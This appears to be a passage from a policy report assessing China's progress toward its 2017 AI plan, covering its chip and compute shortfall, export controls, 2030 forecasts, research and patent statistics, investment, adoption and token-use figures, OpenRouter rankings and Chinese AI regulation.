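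Official statistics also suggest a large gap. *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (China Daily, 2026) reports that MIIT put China's AI computing capacity at 1,590 exaflops in 2025. An H100 performs about a thousandth of an exaflop at 16-bit precision, a common standard for AI training. If MIIT counts at that precision, China had the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s, roughly 1.4 times the capacity of Colossus 2 alone. The figures for China and Colossus 2 are almost a year apart, and China's total probably excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

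China has plenty of electricity for data centers, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's chips use more power for the same work. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will rise from almost three times to nine times. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's total output of computing power in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

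Chinese chips are also individually weaker. In an analysis for the Hudson Institute, Feith writes that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and he credits export controls with much of the American advantage. He writes that Huawei's new Ascend 950PR still lags Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least a few more years.

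Chinese AI companies already use domestic chips to run finished models. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Training a frontier model on such chips is harder, because thousands of them have to work together for weeks. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China examines this claim in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. If the claim is true, large-scale training on domestic chips is possible, though perhaps at a higher cost.

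American export controls explain much of the shortage, but Beijing has added to it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations paper *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the H200 is far better for training than any other chip available in China. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reports that in January 2026 Chinese officials nevertheless ordered a block on H200 imports and told companies to buy the chip only when necessary. Beijing was presumably protecting demand for domestic chips, which put its model developers at some disadvantage.

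### How China stays close with fewer chips

A follower can train a good model with much less computing power than the leader used. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and scored 145. Grok 4, an American model released four months earlier, scored 147 after perhaps 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 120 times as many. The figure for Grok 4 is speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide gap. Later developers know which methods have worked, and Chinese companies have worked hard on efficient designs. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also lists smuggled chips and remote access to foreign hardware among the ways these companies make up for their shortage of computing power.

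Remote access is now harder to get. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 imposes license requirements to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule extends license requirements to five more countries. The Business Times' sources expect the rule to delay GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that the gap could reach nine months.

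Developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers. If two countries have equally good models, a country with ten times the computing power of the other can test more ideas and run many more copies of its model at once. Benchmarks barely reflect this advantage because they measure the quality of a single answer. Money is also a limit, especially for startups, according to Kyle Chan's testimony in Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Efficient design has kept China within a few months of the frontier, but moving ahead would probably take more computing power than China now has.

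### Forecasts for 2030

Bloomberg Intelligence forecast in October 2026 that China would lead in eight of 17 key industries, including large language models, by the end of 2030, according to ifeng's *彭博行业研究：中国AI大模型将在2030年引领全球* (2026). But Bloomberg Intelligence also forecast that American models might keep a slight edge at the frontier, with neither country dominant.

These predictions are compatible if leading in language models means having the strongest industry, with cheap models that many companies use, rather than having the best model. That reading fits better, because the analysts stress China's skill at optimizing software and its advantage in low-cost applications. The count of eight is also weaker evidence about AI than it first seems, since it includes three new-energy industries and biopharmaceutical manufacturing. On this forecast, China would share the lead in AI in 2030, which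 might satisfy a generous reading of "world-leading overall" but would not put China ahead of the United States.

Bloomberg Intelligence expects Chinese AI hardware to be competitive by 2030, though China will still need some foreign semiconductors. Epoch AI's work on chips supports a more sceptical view. It finds that Huawei is stuck with an older generation of manufacturing technology. Huawei hopes to compensate by stacking circuits vertically, but its first Ascend chip built that way is not due until 2030, too late to help much with models released by then.

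Extending past trends does not settle whether Chinese models will overtake American ones, because the result depends on the index used. The analyst scaling01 projected that they would do so in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index but would not catch up at all on Epoch AI's broader index.

The sceptical forecast is more convincing for the frontier, where computing power matters most, while Bloomberg Intelligence's forecast is more convincing for cheap and open models, where China is already strong. Bloomberg Intelligence's forecast also predates the November rule on overseas data centers. The sceptical forecast would look too cautious if a Chinese model took and held first place on a major leaderboard, the milestone that State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* proposes watching for.

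## Checking whether China is the main center of AI research and use

The 2017 plan also asks for influential research and wide use of AI, so trailing in frontier models does not settle whether China is the primary innovation center. At the end of 2026, China led on some of these measures and the United States on others. China published and patented the most, installed the most robots and supplied the most-used models on a large developer platform. The United States produced more notable models, had slightly more of the most-cited papers and attracted 23 times as much private investment.

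Most of the figures in this table come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of AI statistics from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

| Measure | Year | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI papers | 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Share of citations to AI papers | 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited | 2024 | 41 | 46 |
| Share of AI patents granted | 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% |
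| Share of citations to AI patents | 2010–2024 | 29.8% | 51.9% |
| Notable models | 2025 | 30 | 50 |
| Private investment | 2025 | $12.4 billion | $285.9 billion |

### Papers and patents

China probably leads in papers, even though Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39 percent of those published in 2024. The United States would draw level only if American papers outnumbered Chinese ones in this unassigned group by more than a quarter of the group's total, which is unlikely. The count covers only papers in English, so it leaves out what Chinese researchers publish in Chinese. The data are less reliable for trends. The American share fell by three percentage points in the year the unassigned share jumped, so some of that fall may come from missing data.

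The most-cited papers are a better measure of influence, and the American lead among them is shrinking quickly. In 2021 the United States had 64 of the top 100 and China had 33. By 2024 the lead was down to five papers. Papers with authors in both countries count for both, and the ranking can still change as citations build up.

China had about 98,000 AI patents granted in 2024, compared with 16,000 for the United States. But Stanford HAI estimates that 44 percent of Chinese AI patents still have no citations ten years after publication, compared with 19 percent of American ones. The United States leads in total citations, partly because it accounted for 43 percent of new AI patents in 2015 and older patents have had more time to collect citations.

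American patent filings cite Chinese patents much more often than Chinese filings cite American ones. This could mean that Chinese inventions matter more abroad than the totals suggest, but it could also reflect American law, which requires applicants to disclose relevant earlier inventions they know of.

### Models and researchers

Epoch AI compiles the list of notable models by hand, choosing those that advanced the state of the art, drew many citations or had historical importance. The list therefore reflects judgments about significance and is not a complete count of models. A few companies dominate it, with OpenAI making 19 of the American models in 2025 and Alibaba 11 of the Chinese ones.

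Stanford HAI says the United States has more AI talent than any other country, but its data provider, Zeki, does not cover China, the only plausible rival.

MacroPolo did include China in an older count of researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. The largest share of them, about 47 percent, had taken their first degree in China, compared with 18 percent in the United States. But the largest share worked in the United States, at 42 percent, compared with 28 percent in China.

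That American advantage may have shrunk since then. Stanford HAI finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year alone. Zeki's gap matters less for this finding, but the figure does not show how many of the people who didn't move to the United States stayed in China.

### Investment

The gap between the United States and China is largest in investment, and it grew in 2025. Private investment in AI rose by 160 percent in the United States and 32 percent in China, according to Stanford HAI. In generative AI, American companies raised $163.6 billion and Chinese companies $1.5 billion.

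These figures leave out government guidance funds, which invest Chinese state money both to earn a return and to serve industrial policy. The funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. If they had spent all of it in the last ten of those years, that would be about $18 billion a year. Adding that to China's private investment for 2025 gives $31 billion, about a ninth of the American private total. American public funding was much smaller, at about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Counting state funds on both sides therefore narrows the gap but does not close it.

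The data also exclude what large companies spend from their own revenue. Google, which reported more than $150 billion in capital spending in 2025, does not need venture capital to train a model, and neither does Alibaba. This helps explain how China produced 30 notable models with so little private investment.

### Why China leads in volume

Papers and frontier models come from different institutions. Academia wrote 68 percent of the world's AI papers in 2024, and government institutions wrote a quarter of China's. A state that funds universities and institutes can directly raise the number of papers they write. Chinese local governments also subsidized patents for many years, which encouraged companies to file weak ones.

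Companies made 87 of the 95 notable models on Epoch AI's list for 2025. They need expensive computing capacity, and American developers have far more capital and better access to advanced chips. A university can write a good paper using a few rented processors, which are not enough to train a frontier model. China can therefore lead in research for years while the United States leads in notable models. China's gains among the most-cited papers show that its research lead is no longer only in the number of papers.

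### The research fields in the plan

The State Council wanted major breakthroughs by 2030 in four kinds of AI, which Revista Idees' *AI scientific policies in China* lists as brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence. Brain-inspired systems imitate how neurons compute. Autonomous systems, such as drones, act without an operator. Hybrid intelligence combines people and machines on one task, and swarm intelligence comes from many people or machines working together.

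Large language models are not on the list, though they came to dominate the field. The drafters did anticipate part of this change, since DigiChina's translation lists deep learning, the method behind these models, among the trends of 2017. Research has since moved toward generative AI. Stanford HAI classified about 34,000 papers from 2024 under that topic, compared with 14,000 under multi-agent systems (the nearest category to swarm intelligence) and 5,000 under robotics. Some papers fall under more than one topic.

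Language models now also cover some of the areas on the old list. Programmers supervise AI agents that write code, which is a form of hybrid intelligence, and developers run large teams of these agents. Brain-inspired computing remains further from the mainstream.

In *Inside China's mind on AI*, a survey of China's AI strategy, VandeHei (2026) puts China well ahead of the United States in self-driving cars and drones, and notes that the Chinese company DJI has more than 70 percent of the global drone market. But market share is better evidence of manufacturing skill than of advances in autonomy.

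Failing to lead in the four fields the plan lists should count for little in judging whether China has met its goal, because a country that led in all four but trailed in language models would not be the primary center of AI in 2030. The list is more useful for judging the planners, who were right to choose AI but did not identify language models as the branch that would matter most.

### Factories, robots and tokens

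Public figures on the use of AI mostly concern the economy, so the military part of the plan's test is hard to check.

More than 30 percent of Chinese manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI by December 2026, according to an MIIT official cited in Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). The figure excludes small workshops. It also comes without a definition of adoption, so a factory with one AI camera checking for defects could count the same as one that uses AI to plan all its production.

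The result can depend heavily on what counts as using AI. Stanford HAI reports that 88 percent of organizations in a worldwide survey for 2025 used AI, but the share using AI agents was below 10 percent in nearly every business function. The United States is not an obvious leader in everyday use either, ranking 24th in the world for use of generative AI, at 28.3 percent of the population.

China's lead in industrial robots is much clearer. Its factories installed 354,000 in 2025, or 59 percent of the world total, according to International Federation of Robotics figures in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Xinhua reported separately that the United States came second, with about 38,500. Chinese suppliers provided 55 percent of China's new robots, although foreign suppliers' installations grew faster that year. But many industrial robots repeat programmed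 movements and use little or no AI. The count shows that China has machines that could run better AI, but not how many already use AI.

Official data on tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, suggest a boom in use. Daily use in China rose from about 100 billion tokens in early 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026). People's Daily Online's *China rolls out "token factories" to drive AI economy* (2026) reports that it had passed 500 trillion by June, with more than half in Beijing. Use therefore more than tripled in three months, fast even compared with the previous two years. The spread of agents could explain the jump, but so could a count that covers more use than before.

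For China's 1.4 billion people, 500 trillion tokens a day is more than 350,000 per person, or several books' worth of text, so software must be generating and reading most of them. In *Data emerging as accelerator of AI, innovation, report says* (China Daily, 2026), an official at China's internet regulator says that tokens offer a way to observe how deeply AI has penetrated industry. Token counts measure activity better than depth, because an agent that fails at a task several times uses more tokens than one that succeeds on the first try.

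### AI Plus and the shortage of venture capital

Under AI Plus, the State Council wants adoption of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Commentators often misdescribe this as putting AI into 90 percent of the economy. The State Council did not specify whether to count people, companies or devices, so MIIT's 30 percent figure for manufacturers does not measure progress toward the 70 percent target. If owning a phone with an AI agent counts as adoption, phone makers could meet much of the target with little effect on productivity.

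In *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Singer (2025) predicts that AI Plus will fall short because venture capital is scarce. He compares it with Internet Plus, the mid-2010s program that spread online services through the economy. Under that program, Beijing signaled what it wanted, and private investors and local governments paid for many attempts, some of which succeeded. Mobile payment and food delivery already worked and mainly needed money to grow, but he argues that AI needs long development in each setting. For example, a hospital has to fit a model to its medical procedures, regulations and existing software, which can take years.

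Venture funding for Chinese AI startups fell by nearly half in early 2025, just as this work was due to begin. Singer doubted that indebted local governments could replace the lost money.

Later evidence confirms the shortage relative to the United States. Lee's *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* makes this case for 2026, though with the same Stanford figures. Later evidence gives less support to Singer's account of falling investment. Private AI investment in China grew over 2025 as a whole, and by August 2026 China Daily was reporting strong financing for companies in language models and robotics.

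State money is also more plentiful than he expected. Government guidance funds have raised 7.7 trillion yuan in commitments over two decades, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, though this total covers all industries and investors may not have paid in all of it. In October 2026, Caixin reported that a 60 billion yuan state AI fund had invested in a batch of projects. The fund's roughly $9 billion is almost three-quarters of China's private AI investment for 2025, although such funds usually spend their money over several years.

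Singer was probably wrong to treat venture capital as the main constraint. Established companies can pay for their own AI projects, and free open-weight models lower the cost. His point about slow integration is stronger, and the token and adoption figures don't refute it. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, still lists high deployment costs and fragmented uses among the obstacles to large-scale adoption. China may well reach 90 percent if adoption is counted loosely and still be far from the transformation that AI Plus promises.

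### Chinese models on OpenRouter

OpenRouter, an American platform that gives developers access to many companies' models, provides rare data on AI use outside China. In the week to 22 November 2026, it handled 210 trillion tokens. Six of the nine most used models were Chinese and processed 111 trillion, while the three American ones processed 19 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Chinese models therefore processed at least 53 percent of the total. A year earlier, when the platform had about a thirtieth of the traffic, only one of the top nine was Chinese.

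The lead depends heavily on DeepSeek, whose two versions of V4.1 Flash handled 38 percent of all tokens on the platform. It also depends on price. In software implementation, where users spent most, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took 22 percent of spending and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro took 10.1 percent (陈, 2026, *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*). Developers seem to send large volumes of cheap work to Chinese models and pay more for American ones when the task is harder.

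OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. Its traffic averages 30 trillion tokens a day, equal to about 6 percent of China's reported domestic use in June. Yicai Global notes that the data exclude developers' own services, cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run themselves. They therefore omit customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and people who download a Chinese model. The ranking is good evidence that developers who compare prices choose Chinese models, but not that most AI users worldwide do.

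### Laws and ethical norms

China had no binding rules written specifically for AI in 2017. It now has a substantial set.

| Rules | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | register influential algorithms; let users turn off personalization |
| Deepfakes and other synthetic media | January 2023 | label misleading content; verify users' identities |
| Generative AI services | August 2023 | use lawful training data; assess and register influential public services |
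| Facial recognition | June 2025 | offer other ways to prove identity |
| Labeling of AI-generated content | September 2025 | add visible labels and hidden ones in the file data |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | support AI research; strengthen ethics rules and risk monitoring |

Authorities routinely apply at least some of these rules. Beijing alone had registered 242 large models for public use by October 2026, according to People's Daily Online. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that, by the Chinese market regulator's count, China has also led the development of 78 international AI standards, including 49 for particular sectors. The regulator gave no comparable figures for other countries.

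China has no national law dedicated to AI, according to Caixin. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, said that the government would speed up work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, along with rules for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. In July the NDRC had already promised to speed up the AI Law, according to Sina, and in March the justice minister had made a similar promise about AI legislation. None of these statements included a date for passing a law.

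China's rules now cover far more than they did in 2017 or 2023, so it has met the plan's target of "more comprehensive" rules. But most of the AI-specific rules are departmental regulations, and they deal mainly with content and services for the public. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that the minister of state security wants a comprehensive system for controlling AI risks, as technical advances outpace existing laws. A stricter test would require a national AI law by 2030. China had not passed one by December 2026, but it still has time.
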